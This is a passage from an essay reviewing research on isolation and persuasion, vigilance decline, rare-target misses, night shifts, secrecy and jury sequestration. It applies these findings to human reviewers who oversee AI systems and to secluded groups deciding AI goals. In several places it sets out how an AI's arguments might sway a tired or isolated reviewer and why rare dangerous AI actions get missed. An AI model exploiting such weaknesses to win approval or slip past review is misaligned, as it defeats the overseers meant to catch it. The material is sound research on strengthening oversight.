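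Hebb and his students thought the propaganda was the only part of the experiments with lasting effects. Williams recounts that some of the isolated students were still borrowing library books on psychical research two weeks later. Others reported being afraid of ghosts at night, and one was trying to use telepathy to win at poker. These anecdotes don't show how many people changed their minds permanently.

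The isolated students listened to the recording more often, which may also explain their larger change. Hearing an argument several times may be enough to make it more convincing. Isolation would then have made them keener to listen but no easier to persuade on each hearing.

### Soldiers in dark cubicles

The US Army paid for a much larger programme in Monterey, California, prompted partly by reports about American prisoners in the Korean War. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) describes its main experiments. Of 551 soldiers who had just finished training, 401 volunteered. The researchers chose 176 of them at random to spend up to four days alone in dark, soundproof cubicles measuring seven feet by nine. Another 176 volunteers served as controls and lived almost normally on the base.

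Random assignment and a large sample make this stronger evidence than most research on polar or space crews. But 65 of the 176 isolated men asked to leave early, so the later tests included only those who coped best, and the results may understate the effect on everyone else.

In the propaganda test, 45 isolated men and 64 controls heard a three-minute message about Turkey and its people. The message had a favourable and an unfavourable version, and each man heard the one that contradicted the opinion he had given before the experiment. The isolated men had been in their cubicles for 48 hours by then. Over the next 75 minutes, everyone could replay the message as often as they liked.

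As at McGill, the isolated men asked for more repeats. About 58% of them made more requests than the typical participant, compared with 39% of the controls. But their opinions did not change more. A simple average of the published subgroup figures gives a shift of about three points for the isolated men and nearly five for the controls, whereas at McGill the isolated men shifted more. Isolated men with higher scores on the Army's aptitude test moved by less than two points. Those with lower scores moved by a little over four, no more than the controls.

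Myers and colleagues suggest that the subject matter explains the conflict with the McGill results. In their view, Bexton's students knew little about the paranormal and started out fairly neutral, so they only had to form an opinion, while the soldiers had to give one up and adopt the opposite. Suedfeld, however, cites a pilot study in which McGill undergraduates disbelieved in the paranormal, though people can disbelieve in it without having thought about it much.

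Another test examined whether isolation affected how often men went along with a group. After about 72 hours, 39 isolated men and 40 controls listened to series of rapid tones and picked out the two that matched. Each man believed that four others were doing the same task and heard three of them answer before him, but the voices were recordings. On six of the 18 problems, the voices agreed on a wrong answer. The men went along with them 140 times, about 30% of the time, and the isolated men did so no more often than the controls.

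The researchers found a difference only among the 49 men who had made at least one mistake on a practice version. In this group, 82% of the isolated men with lower aptitude scores conformed more than the typical participant, compared with between 36% and 46% of the isolated men with higher scores and of both control groups. Each subgroup had only about a dozen men, so the result needed repeating before anyone relied on it.

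The clearest sign that isolated men were more easily influenced came from a test in which the researchers made no argument. They told 124 men that the task was to learn two lists of words, one of which included four nationalities. For some men, "Greeks" always came with pleasant words such as "kind" and "Armenians" with unpleasant ones such as "cruel". For the others, the pairings were reversed. The men then rated the nationalities. Among the 83 who did not guess the purpose, the pairings shifted the isolated men's ratings by an average of 2.7 points in the intended direction, compared with 0.5 for the controls. Nearly all of that difference came from men with lower aptitude scores.

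Isolated men who guessed the purpose seemed to resist influence at first, but when the researchers asked for ratings again after the isolation had ended, these men appeared to have been influenced about as much as the isolated men who had not guessed. Myers and colleagues suggest that resentment of the experimenters had suppressed the effect until then. Only 13 isolated men had guessed, so the finding is tentative, but it raises the possibility that someone can recognize an attempt to influence them, reject it at the time and still be partly persuaded.

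By then the isolated men and the controls no longer differed significantly, so the extra influence did not last in the way that Hebb's students described. The researchers still listed "increased susceptibility to influence" among the effects of four days of isolation. That conclusion fits the word-pairing test but is too strong in general, because the isolated men did not give way to open argument more than the controls did, and only one subgroup gave way more to a group.

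### Suedfeld's test of complex thinking

Peter Suedfeld, then a doctoral student at Princeton, thought the Army's message had been too obvious and the soldiers' opinions too firm. He also suspected the effect of isolation depended on how people think. His dissertation appears to describe the same experiment as his 1964 article.

Suedfeld asked 334 student volunteers to complete sentences about relationships, authority and uncertainty. He classed students as "concrete" thinkers if their answers relied on simple, fixed judgments, and as more "abstract" if their answers combined several points of view. He then selected 60 students with neutral opinions about Turks, 20 from each of three levels of abstractness. The top level was only moderately abstract, because he could not find enough highly abstract thinkers.

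Half of each group lay in a dark, quiet room for about 24 hours. The other half spent the day around Princeton, mostly in the library, and slept in the laboratory basement. Suedfeld told everyone that he was studying how an unusual environment affects learning. Near the end, both halves lay in the dark and heard the same passage once. It contained strong arguments in favour of Turks, then slightly weaker ones against them.

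The students rated Turks before and after on a scale from 3 to 21. The table shows how many points more favourable their ratings became.

| Style of thinking | Isolated | Not isolated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 4.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Intermediate | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| More abstract | 1.0 | -0.7 | 1.7 |
| All | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The isolated students changed significantly more than the others (P < 0.01). Everyone heard the passage only once, so extra repetition cannot explain the difference, though it could explain the one at McGill. This is the best evidence from the period that isolation can make people more responsive to an argument.

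The evidence that complex thinkers are protected is much weaker. Suedfeld concluded that isolation had a much stronger effect on concrete thinkers because only their change was significant. But concrete thinkers also changed their views more without isolation. Isolation added 2.9 points for concrete thinkers and 1.7 for abstract ones (last column). With ten people in each cell, that gap could easily be chance, and Suedfeld's test for it (the interaction between isolation and thinking style) was not significant. Dividing the students by scholastic aptitude scores instead gave no significant interaction either, so the pattern among the soldiers did not recur.

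It is also unclear whether the isolated students judged the passage badly. The favourable case was stronger, so someone who weighed both sides carefully might reasonably become a little more favourable. Suedfeld acknowledged that a moderate change could reflect a sensible use of information. The controls, whose views hardly changed, may have cared less about a passage on Turkey after a day in the library.

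A reviewer who becomes more open to an AI's good arguments does her job better, but she does it worse if she also gives way to bad ones. None of these experiments compared sound arguments with unsound ones, so they cannot show whether isolation makes people more open to good arguments alone or to bad ones as well.

### Hunger for stimulation, weaker thinking or expectation

One explanation for the results is that people with nothing to see or hear start to crave stimulation of any kind. In another of Bexton's experiments, isolated students asked for records that most people found unpleasant. Suedfeld's isolated students rated the passage more favourably than the controls did, regardless of thinking style, and he took this as support for the explanation.

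But the soldiers seem to have wanted information more than sound. When pulling a lever produced a plain tone, the isolated men pulled it for about as long as the controls. When pulling it silenced a noise the researchers had described as possibly unpleasant, 70% of the isolated men were still pulling it after 20 minutes, compared with 23% of the controls. Many said they just wanted to be left alone until the four days were over, and some found even meaningful sounds upsetting because these reminded them of the outside world.

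The isolated soldiers asked for more repeats of the propaganda because they craved information, but it did not persuade them.

Isolation might instead weaken critical thinking. Suedfeld proposed that isolated people become less able to combine conflicting information, and so accept one side and ignore the other. The Army experiments give this some support. Isolated men did worse than controls at finding rules from examples and at a series of mental subtractions, though they were as good at simple sums and slightly better at holding items in memory. A person in that state might follow an argument but fail to notice what was wrong with it.

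Nobody tested that link directly. Suedfeld's isolated students remembered about as much of the passage as the controls, roughly 42 of its 72 points, so they had not missed the counterargument by failing to listen. He did not ask them to find its flaws or explain how they had weighed the two sides.

A third possibility is that participants did what they thought the experimenter expected. The psychiatrist and psychologist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues participants use to work out what an experiment is about and how they ought to behave. These include rumours, instructions, equipment and the experimenter's manner. In *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (1969), Orne argues that volunteers usually want an experiment to succeed and adapt to such cues without meaning to deceive anyone. They also put a lot of trust in the setting. In one study,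 people agreed to pick up a venomous snake with their bare hands because they assumed, correctly, that the researchers had taken precautions.

Orne and Scheibe tested this account of sensory deprivation in 1964 by keeping the alarming cues and removing the deprivation. *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* (Orne, 1966) describes the experiment. Ten volunteers went through a medical and psychological screening, heard repeated assurances that the experiment was safe, and signed a form releasing the researchers from liability. The researchers showed them a red "panic button" and asked them to report any strange sights, smells or other experiences into a microphone. Each person then spent four hours in a well-lit room with a comfortable chair, a desk, food, water and some optional arithmetic.

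A control group spent four hours in the same room without the screening, the form or the button. The researchers told them they were controls for a sensory deprivation experiment. The two groups differed significantly on the tests afterwards (P < 0.01), and the differences resembled those that other researchers had attributed to sensory deprivation.

The experiment shows that expectations alone can produce such effects, though Orne added that it does not rule out real effects of deprivation. He does not mention a test of persuasion, so the result casts doubt on the McGill and Princeton findings but does not overturn them. In *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* (1991), Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill thought the question worth re-examining because researchers by then widely regarded restricted stimulation as beneficial. Volunteers might therefore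 expect a pleasant rest rather than the distress that a panic button suggests.

The Army researchers had run their own check on whether expectation could explain their results. They put 120 other soldiers in the cubicles for half an hour and asked them to predict how four days there would feel. These men came close on how low the isolated men's mood would be during the four days, but underestimated how good it had been beforehand. On a detailed questionnaire, they were right about only five of 23 areas of experience, and the results directly contradicted them on eight. Expectation could therefore explain some of the low mood, but probably not all the details of what the isolated men reported. One weakness of the check is that a man who has spent three days in a cubicle has had much longer to work out what the researchers want.

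Expectation also does not explain the word-pairing results well. If the isolated men had been trying to help the experimenters, those who guessed the purpose should have shown the largest change, but during isolation they showed less change than those who had not guessed. In Suedfeld's study, the cover story about learning gave students little reason to think he wanted them to like Turks. But his isolated students had a release switch and strict rules about lying still, which may have led them to take the exercise, including the passage, more seriously than the controls did.

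All three explanations may be partly right. Hunger for information best explains why people asked to hear more, while weaker thinking is a plausible but untested reason for the change in Suedfeld's students. Orne's criticism applies most strongly to what people said about their own experiences.

### When restriction is short and chosen

Short periods of sensory deprivation can be harmless or even pleasant, despite the frightening reputation it gained from the early experiments. The neurophysiologist John Lilly, who had visited Hebb's laboratory, floated in a dark tank of water at body temperature. Williams explains that Lilly and his colleague Jay Shurley let the person in the tank, rather than the observer, control the session. The method is still used today as flotation therapy, in which people lie in warm salt water to relax.

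Sessions last from about half an hour to several hours. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* links them with less anxiety and lower cortisol. According to the paper, whether restriction helps or harms depends mainly on its duration, the person's vulnerability and whether they chose it freely. Leach similarly distinguishes isolation from solitude, a temporary state that people often seek out and find restorative.

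Openness to influence may be useful in treatment. In a study that Suedfeld describes, Gibby and Adams kept psychiatric patients in darkness and silence for four hours, then played them a 14-minute message telling them they were more likeable and worthwhile than they believed. These patients' opinions of themselves improved more than those of patients who only heard the message, only spent time in isolation, or did neither. This design separates the effect of the message from that of isolation better than the McGill experiment did. However, patients hoping for treatment have a strong reason to welcome a favorable message about themselves.

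Some people find isolation unpleasant even when they choose it. The soldiers in Monterey had volunteered and could leave at any time, and more than a third left early. Afterwards, only half of the isolated men were willing to take part in another such experiment, compared with seven in eight of the controls. The isolated men, however, showed no lasting rise in anxiety on a standard questionnaire.

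### From the cubicle to the office

People in an office or a sealed habitat experience very little of this deprivation. The night reviewer reads for hours in a lit room, so she is more likely to have too much information than too little. Each member of the Mars-500 crew had five companions, regular work and messages from outside. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* makes the same point about polar stations, submarines and spacecraft, where people have monotony and too little stimulation, but still have some.

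Orne and Scheibe's room, with its desk, chair and optional arithmetic, was more like an office than any other room in these experiments. People who spent four hours there without alarming preparations, such as signing a waiver and being shown a panic button, did not show the effects seen in the group that had them. This suggests that managers should be careful how they introduce secluded work, because alarming preparations may lead people to look for signs that isolation is harming their minds.

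The experiments also don't show what loneliness contributes. Suedfeld's isolated students lost light, sound, movement and company all at once. So did the soldiers, except that they could move around their cubicles. To find out whether the lack of company matters, researchers would have needed a group who spent the same time alone in an ordinary furnished room with books. The man in the sealed residence would be in roughly that situation, but for a year. Leach reports that nearly every study of involuntary isolation lasting ten days or more has found psychological harm, but such harm does not necessarily make a person easier to persuade.

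Another difference is that the students and soldiers heard recordings, which could not respond to objections, whereas an AI can answer the reviewer's questions. This gives the AI more chances to convince her, but she can also use her questions to expose a weak argument. The conversation is more likely to help her if she can check the answers against something other than the AI.

Her starting opinion probably also matters. Suedfeld doubted that a day of deprivation would change strong attitudes on subjects central to a person's life. A reviewer has no strong attitude about whether a particular set of files is safe to delete, so she resembles his neutral students more than the soldiers who already had a view of Turkey. The man deciding what an AI should aim for has deeper convictions at stake, though he may well be undecided on the specific question he must answer.

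Unlike the students, the reviewer knows that her job is to look for mistakes. The suspicion that rose in one Concordia crew was about crewmates, so isolation can't be relied on to make her more wary of the AI. Her training might make her more wary, but the results from the soldiers who saw through the word-pairing test suggest that knowing someone may be trying to influence her will not always be enough to protect her.

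## Monotonous monitoring and long shifts in secure workplaces

Unlike the soldiers in the dark cubicles, who had almost nothing to perceive, people on a monitoring job have plenty to look at, but hardly any of it matters. During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

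Mackworth's participants watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in equal steps for up to two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, all of it occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half within the first 15.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that Mackworth could reduce or prevent the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a manager who tells tired reviewers to concentrate harder will probably achieve little. The decline doesn't depend on isolation. The airmen had crewmates beside them, and people show the same decline in laboratory sessions of less than an hour.

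### Depleted attention or a wandering mind

One explanation is that watching for rare signals uses up limited mental resources, so people become worse at telling a signal from a harmless event. Another is that they get bored and their minds wander, although they could still do the task if they concentrated. If the night reviewer's mental resources are depleted, she may read a suspicious command carefully at five in the morning and fail to see what is wrong with it. If her mind is wandering, she isn't really reading the command, though she would spot the problem if she did.

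People may also become more cautious and, after an hour with few signals, stop reporting doubtful ones. Researchers therefore try to separate sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before reporting a signal.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, which appeared to support depletion. But Klein and Feltmate explain that the usual calculation can make caution look like lost ability. Suppose a participant raises almost no false alarms at the start and then becomes more cautious. Her false alarms can hardly decrease, so only her correct detections drop noticeably, and the formula shows a loss of sensitivity.

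McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, used a method that avoids much of this problem. Their 356 participants watched pairs of small marks and reported when the gap between them exceeded a set size. Because the gap varied, the researchers could distinguish people who misjudged narrow differences from people who missed even obvious ones. Over time, participants became more cautious and had more lapses, in which they responded regardless of what was on the screen. The data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, even though the researchers had made the task demanding to produce one.

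The increase in lapses fits a meta-analysis by Zanesco and colleagues (2025), *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance*. It combined almost half a million answers from more than 10,000 people who were asked, while doing a task, where their attention was. Their minds wandered more as the task went on. Growing tiredness could cause both the mind-wandering and the missed signals, so this finding doesn't prove that mind-wandering causes people to miss signals.

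Boredom alone also doesn't easily explain why harder tasks sometimes produce a steeper decline. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, participants had to hold back a routine response whenever a particular item appeared. Their accuracy fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks when demands were high, but stayed at about 65% when demands were low. An older air traffic control experiment for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had a similar result. Forty-eight men watched a display for two hours, and responses slowed only among those with 16 targets on it, not among those with four or eight.

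Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for all the findings. Recent results favour attention lapses and caution over depletion as the usual cause of declining vigilance. This is fairly good news for reviewers, because a break or a more interesting task may restore attention that has only drifted.

In the experiment closest to her work, reported by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, participants imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Every second and a half, they saw four three-digit numbers representing activity on four servers. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, but the two overlapped so much that participants had to estimate the average of all four numbers. One display in five showed malicious activity.

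Among the 180 people in the analysis, detection fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, which is consistent with no change. The estimated rate of lapses rose from 5% to 7%, but people also became better at judging the numbers, which partly made up for the lapses. However, the session lasted just 12 minutes, and malicious activity was far more common than it is likely to be in the reviewer's records. Participants also judged quantities rather than anyone's intentions.

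### When almost everything is harmless

In most vigilance experiments the signal soon disappears, but the reviewer's records stay on the screen until she moves on, as an X-ray does for a radiologist. Even when people can keep looking, they miss things if there is rarely anything to find, a pattern known as the low-prevalence effect.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a task resembling baggage screening, volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping pictures of everyday objects and could take as long as they liked. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Some misses in such tasks are hasty responses, and people often catch them if they can correct their last answer. A reviewer might therefore benefit from a short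 delay before an approval takes effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer that nothing was there, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices, so expertise may offer little protection. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that the average is too high. More than half of the eligible results were missing because the original papers had not reported enough data.

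Becoming more willing to say "nothing there" makes sense if every error is equally bad. If one record in a thousand shows an AI doing something dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time. But she will be useless, because her job is to catch the one record she gets wrong.

Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. This seems to conflict with Mackworth's success with feedback. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* also found a benefit: occasional feedback reduced the fall in measured sensitivity over 18 minutes from 1.09 to 0.40 standard deviations. The difference may be timing, as occasional feedback can renew people's effort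 without repeatedly reminding them how rare the targets are. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given after a block of searches, but all their evidence on that came from one publication.

Without feedback, people sorting items into categories sometimes make the opposite mistake and start to include milder examples as clear ones become rarer. If an AI's behaviour improved, a reviewer might begin to flag things she would have passed a year earlier. Researchers have seen this broadening less often in search tasks than in classification tasks, and her job involves both.

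The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting short bursts of searches with many targets and feedback improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. That paired searching failed is discouraging for any plan that relies on a second person looking at the same screen, though an independent check by someone who hasn't seen the first person's answer could still help.

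Wolfe's team later tested newly trained American airport screeners. Hopkin explains in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that banned objects were rare in the first three sets of images and the last, but common in the fourth. The screeners detected more of them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last. Airports use a related method called threat image projection, which inserts images of fictional weapons into 1% to 4% of scans. It makes targets less rare and records how many each screener catches.

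An average detection rate can still hide dangers that people almost never find. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They were playing for fun, so professionals might do better. But a reviewer who practises on common kinds of AI misbehaviour could improve her overall score and still miss a kind she has hardly ever seen. The players were not working in isolation, so she would face the same difficulty in a busy office.

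### Breaks, night work and long shifts

European rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. They must then take a ten-minute break or move to another task. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) tested whether professional screeners needed this limit, which Buser thought probably came from laboratory work on vigilance.

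In the first study, 71 screeners inspected images for an hour in a laboratory. Some took a break every 20 minutes and others worked straight through. Detection did not decline in either group, and the breaks did not affect it. The screeners who worked without a break reported more distress, which could matter more over months than over an hour.

Buser then spent four months following 41 screeners at an international airport who worked in a room away from the passengers. One group could work sessions of up to 60 minutes, and the other kept to 20. Detection declined with time only when screeners were handling many images a minute. As a session went on, screeners decided faster and rejected fewer bags. Those who worked longer did not report more distress, perhaps because they could stop whenever they felt tired. Screeners differed greatly in how long they worked and how long they preferred to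 work, and Buser suggested more flexible sessions, possibly extended to 30 or 40 minutes.

Pace may therefore matter more for the reviewer than a fixed limit on continuous reading. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez also found that detection dropped only at high workload (more than 5.4 images a minute), and then by just two percentage points. An AI can produce records far faster than a person can read them, so the reviewer's pace depends on how many her employer expects her to check.

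Some early evidence suggests that overseeing AI is tiring in itself. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which those who did a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. The fatigue was self-reported, and people who did more oversight may also have had harder jobs. Hallsworth thinks the same person can be overloaded and understimulated on the same day. Giving them fewer records to review would reduce the overload but could make the understimulation worse.

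In a 2003 review of shift work, Folkard and Tucker estimated that the risk of accidents and injuries was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and about 36% higher on a fourth consecutive night than on the first. In a later analysis, Folkard and Lombardi estimated that 12-hour shifts carried about 28% more risk than eight-hour shifts. Most of this evidence comes from industry, where a slow reaction or a clumsy movement can cause an injury, so the figures can't be read as rates of bad decisions.

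Hospital research bears more directly on judgment. In 2004, Landrigan and colleagues compared two schedules for junior doctors in intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, the doctors made 36% more serious errors than on a schedule with shifts capped at about 16 hours. They also made more than five times as many serious diagnostic errors. Doctors weigh incomplete evidence when they make a diagnosis, much as the reviewer does when she decides whether an odd sequence of commands is dangerous.

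Shorter shifts don't always help, however. In 2020, Landrigan and colleagues published a larger trial covering six children's intensive care units. Doctors made more serious errors after the hospitals abolished 24-hour shifts, about 97 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79, but each doctor was also looking after more patients. Once the researchers adjusted for patient load, the shorter schedule no longer appeared worse. An employer that shortens night shifts without hiring more reviewers could likewise reduce fatigue but increase the work each reviewer does per hour.

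Hospital wards are full of colleagues and patients, so isolation does not explain these errors. The more likely causes are long hours and working when the body is ready for sleep, as on submarines whose watches do not fit a 24-hour day.

### Nuclear missile crews

American missile officers work long, monotonous shifts in secrecy and confinement. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, they work in pairs on 24-hour alerts in capsules about 60 feet underground, ready to launch missiles if ordered. One officer can sleep while the other watches the console. They go home between alerts, so their lives are more like the night reviewer's than a submariner's.

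In 2013 the Associated Press reported that an unpublished RAND study of the missile force had found signs of burnout among roughly 100 people. They felt exhausted, micromanaged and at constant risk of failure. The group included launch officers, guards and maintenance workers. The last two groups don't spend their shifts sealed in the underground capsules, so confinement there can't be the only reason for the burnout.

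The following January, the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom had shared answers to a monthly test. By the end of the month it had suspended 92 of about 190 launch officers at the base, some for cheating and others for knowing about it and not reporting it. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, and many officers believed they needed 100%. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said the officers had cheated to get perfect scores rather than to pass. When the Air Force retested its launch crews, about 95% passed.

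The official investigation, led by Lieutenant General James Holmes, blamed a culture in which leaders demanded perfection and micromanaged their crews. The Air Force removed nine officers from leadership posts at Malmstrom and changed the monthly test to pass or fail. The commander of the missile wing resigned.

Isolation is a weak explanation for the cheating at Malmstrom. The officers took the tests above ground and texted each other answers, which required contact with colleagues. A few weeks later, the US Navy disclosed cheating on qualification tests among instructors at a reactor training site in South Carolina, who worked on shore and were not isolated. Tedious alerts may still have lowered the missile crews' morale, and a small, closed group may find it easier to treat cheating as normal. To measure those effects, researchers would have to compare missile crews with office workers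 who faced the same tests and penalties.

The scandal suggests a risk in using planted incidents to test AI overseers. If a reviewer's promotion depends on catching every one, she has a reason to learn to recognize the fakes, or to ask a colleague who worked the previous shift about them. Buser cites research in which a third of projected threat images looked unrealistic, so a screener could score well by recognizing the fakes, and even a perfect record would be weak evidence of how she handles real threats.

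### Secrets and windowless rooms

Research on secrecy mostly concerns private life. In *The Experience of Secrecy* (2017), the psychologist Michael Slepian and his colleagues Jinseok Chun and Malia Mason collected reports on more than 13,000 secrets, such as affairs and lies. People found their minds wandering to a secret about twice as often as they had to hide it from someone. Reported well-being was lower among people who thought about their secrets more often, but it had little relation to how often they had to hide them.

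A work secret differs from an affair because the reviewer's employer requires her to keep it, she has no reason to feel ashamed of it, and she can discuss it with colleagues who have the same clearance. Slepian's findings are therefore a reason to ask whether she keeps thinking at home about an alarming record, but they don't show that she will. If she does, she may sleep worse and start the next shift tired.

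Secrecy can affect her judgment more directly, even if keeping the secret doesn't distress her, because she can't get a second opinion from anyone who lacks clearance.

No published study appears to have examined judgment among staff in windowless classified facilities. The nearest evidence is about sleep. In 2014, Boubekri and colleagues compared 27 day workers in windowless workplaces with 22 whose workplaces had windows. Those with windows got more light at work and slept an average of 46 minutes longer a night. The two groups had different jobs, which may explain part of the difference in sleep. The night reviewer would gain little from a window because it is dark for most of her shift, but colleagues who work in the same room by day could lose most of their daylight in winter.

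## Deliberation in seclusion, from juries to proposals for AI

Courts sometimes sequester a jury to keep outside information from reaching it, whereas secure workplaces isolate people to keep information from getting out. Sequestered jurors usually live in a hotel, supervised by court officers, until they reach a verdict. They may not follow news about the case or discuss it with anyone outside. Some proposals for AI rest on a similar hope that people will reach sounder conclusions if outsiders can't pressure them.

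### Sequestered juries

A jury should decide on the evidence it hears in court. A newspaper report, a threat or a husband's firm opinion could also sway a juror, and lawyers would have no chance to challenge it. Sequestration keeps these influences out, but it also separates jurors from the people they normally turn to when upset. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Through the Eyes of the Juror* (1998), a manual for American judges, many measures that protect a jury's integrity add to jurors' stress. One juror could not face family dinners for fear of crying and being unable to explain why. That juror was evidently going home at night, as the night reviewer does, so a ban on discussing one's work can be a strain even without confinement.

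The manual draws on answers from more than 1,300 people, including judges, jurors and people who reported for jury duty but never served. About a third of those who reported for duty described some stress, though few had clinical levels of it. Among 37 jurors in death penalty cases, 86% described stress, compared with 25% of 432 people who never sat on a jury. Jurors in death penalty cases see disturbing evidence and must decide whether to sentence someone to death, so sequestration may explain none of the gap.

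Researchers know much less about how sequestration affects verdicts. The Jury Expert, a publication for trial consultants, notes that there is little research on how stressed jurors make decisions. Nobody appears to have sequestered real juries at random and compared their verdicts with those of other juries. Judges tend to sequester juries in notorious cases, which differ from ordinary ones in many other ways. New York once required sequestration in all criminal cases, at a cost of about $4 million a year, and then dropped the rule. Comparing verdicts from before and after the change could help show whether sequestration affected them, although other things changed over the same years.

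Concerns about sequestering juries rest on argument rather than data. A juror who badly wants to go home may give in to the majority, or take out their resentment on one side of the case. Sequestered jurors also spend a lot of time with court officers, whom they may associate with the prosecution. Carol Menaker, who once served on a sequestered jury, said in Suavv's *Can We Come Back from the Worst Thing We’ve Ever Done?* that she and other jurors felt held against their will. She doubts that people so desperate to get home can reach a just verdict.

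Menaker's account is one person's memory, but the incentive she describes is real. The man in the sealed residence has a reason to stop thinking too early if he can leave only by giving an answer, and a reason never to finish if the residence is delightful.

Sequestration also keeps jurors together in the evenings, when they may be tempted to discuss the case before they have heard all the evidence. In a 2018 study, Kerr and Jung found that this kind of early discussion can bias verdicts systematically, according to Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*. Seclusion may therefore shield a group from outside influence while increasing its members' influence on one another.

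### Discussion among the like-minded

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested what happens when people discuss politics with others who already agree with them. They recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Each group included residents of only one city and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The shift also appeared in anonymous answers, so people were not just saying what they thought their group wanted to hear.

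Researchers call this group polarization and usually give two reasons for it. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments members hear favour that side, and some are new to them. Members also want the others to think well of them, so they move towards the group's view or a little beyond it. Sunstein (2009) argued that separation from outsiders strengthens the effect, because members can dismiss outside views and nothing interrupts the shift. That would be a serious problem for any small group that spent a year in seclusion deciding what an AI should aim for.

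But polarization is not inevitable. In 2012 Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä ran an experiment in Finland with 207 people who held clear views on immigration. They randomly assigned people to like-minded or evenly mixed groups. Everyone first heard a factual briefing. Each group then talked for about four hours, with a break for lunch. A trained moderator in each group read out rules about respecting others, giving reasons and staying open to other views. The researchers scored opinions from 0 to 14, with higher scores for more favourable views of immigration.

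Sceptics in mixed groups moved from 4.33 to 6.12. Sceptics in like-minded groups moved 0.67 points in the favourable direction, whereas automatic polarization would have made them more hostile. Sceptics in a control group moved almost as much, 0.49 points, without discussion. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the like-minded groups did not polarize than that talking made them more tolerant.

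Supporters of immigration did polarize slightly in like-minded groups, while supporters in the control group became a little less favourable. The polarization came from supporters who learned nothing new about immigration that day. This fits the idea that new information protects a group from polarizing, though people who learn easily may also differ in other ways.

The Finnish team gave every like-minded group a moderator and rules, so they could not show that the moderator and rules prevented polarization. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) describes an experiment in which like-minded groups discussed a linguistic minority, some with rules for deliberation and some without. Only the groups without rules polarized. The researchers assigned the rules at random, so this is good evidence that the way a group talks affects whether it polarizes.

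Larger events point the same way. In a Deliberative Poll, people discuss policy in small groups designed to encourage a fair hearing for every side. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 of these polls. It placed opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each group's average moved towards the end it started nearer to. A group that went from 0.6 to 0.7 had polarized by 0.1, and one that went from 0.4 to 0.5 had moderated by 0.1. The groups did not routinely or strongly polarize, and if anything they tended slightly to moderate.

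These results do not contradict the ones from Colorado, because Deliberative Polls are organized to bring in opposing arguments. They are also weak evidence about long stays, because the Finnish groups were made up of strangers who spent a few hours together and did not know that the researchers had sorted them by opinion. A group that shared a habitat for a year would form loyalties, and Sunstein has argued that solidarity strengthens polarization.

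Opinions can change a great deal in a structured discussion. In one event, support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%, as Colorado Politics (2026) reported. The drop does not show whether the later view was better. For Luskin and colleagues, an opinion is more appropriate for a person the closer it is to that person's "full-consideration" attitude, the one they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. The researchers admit that nobody ever knows what this attitude is, and they use it only as a concept.

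### Christiano's person in a box

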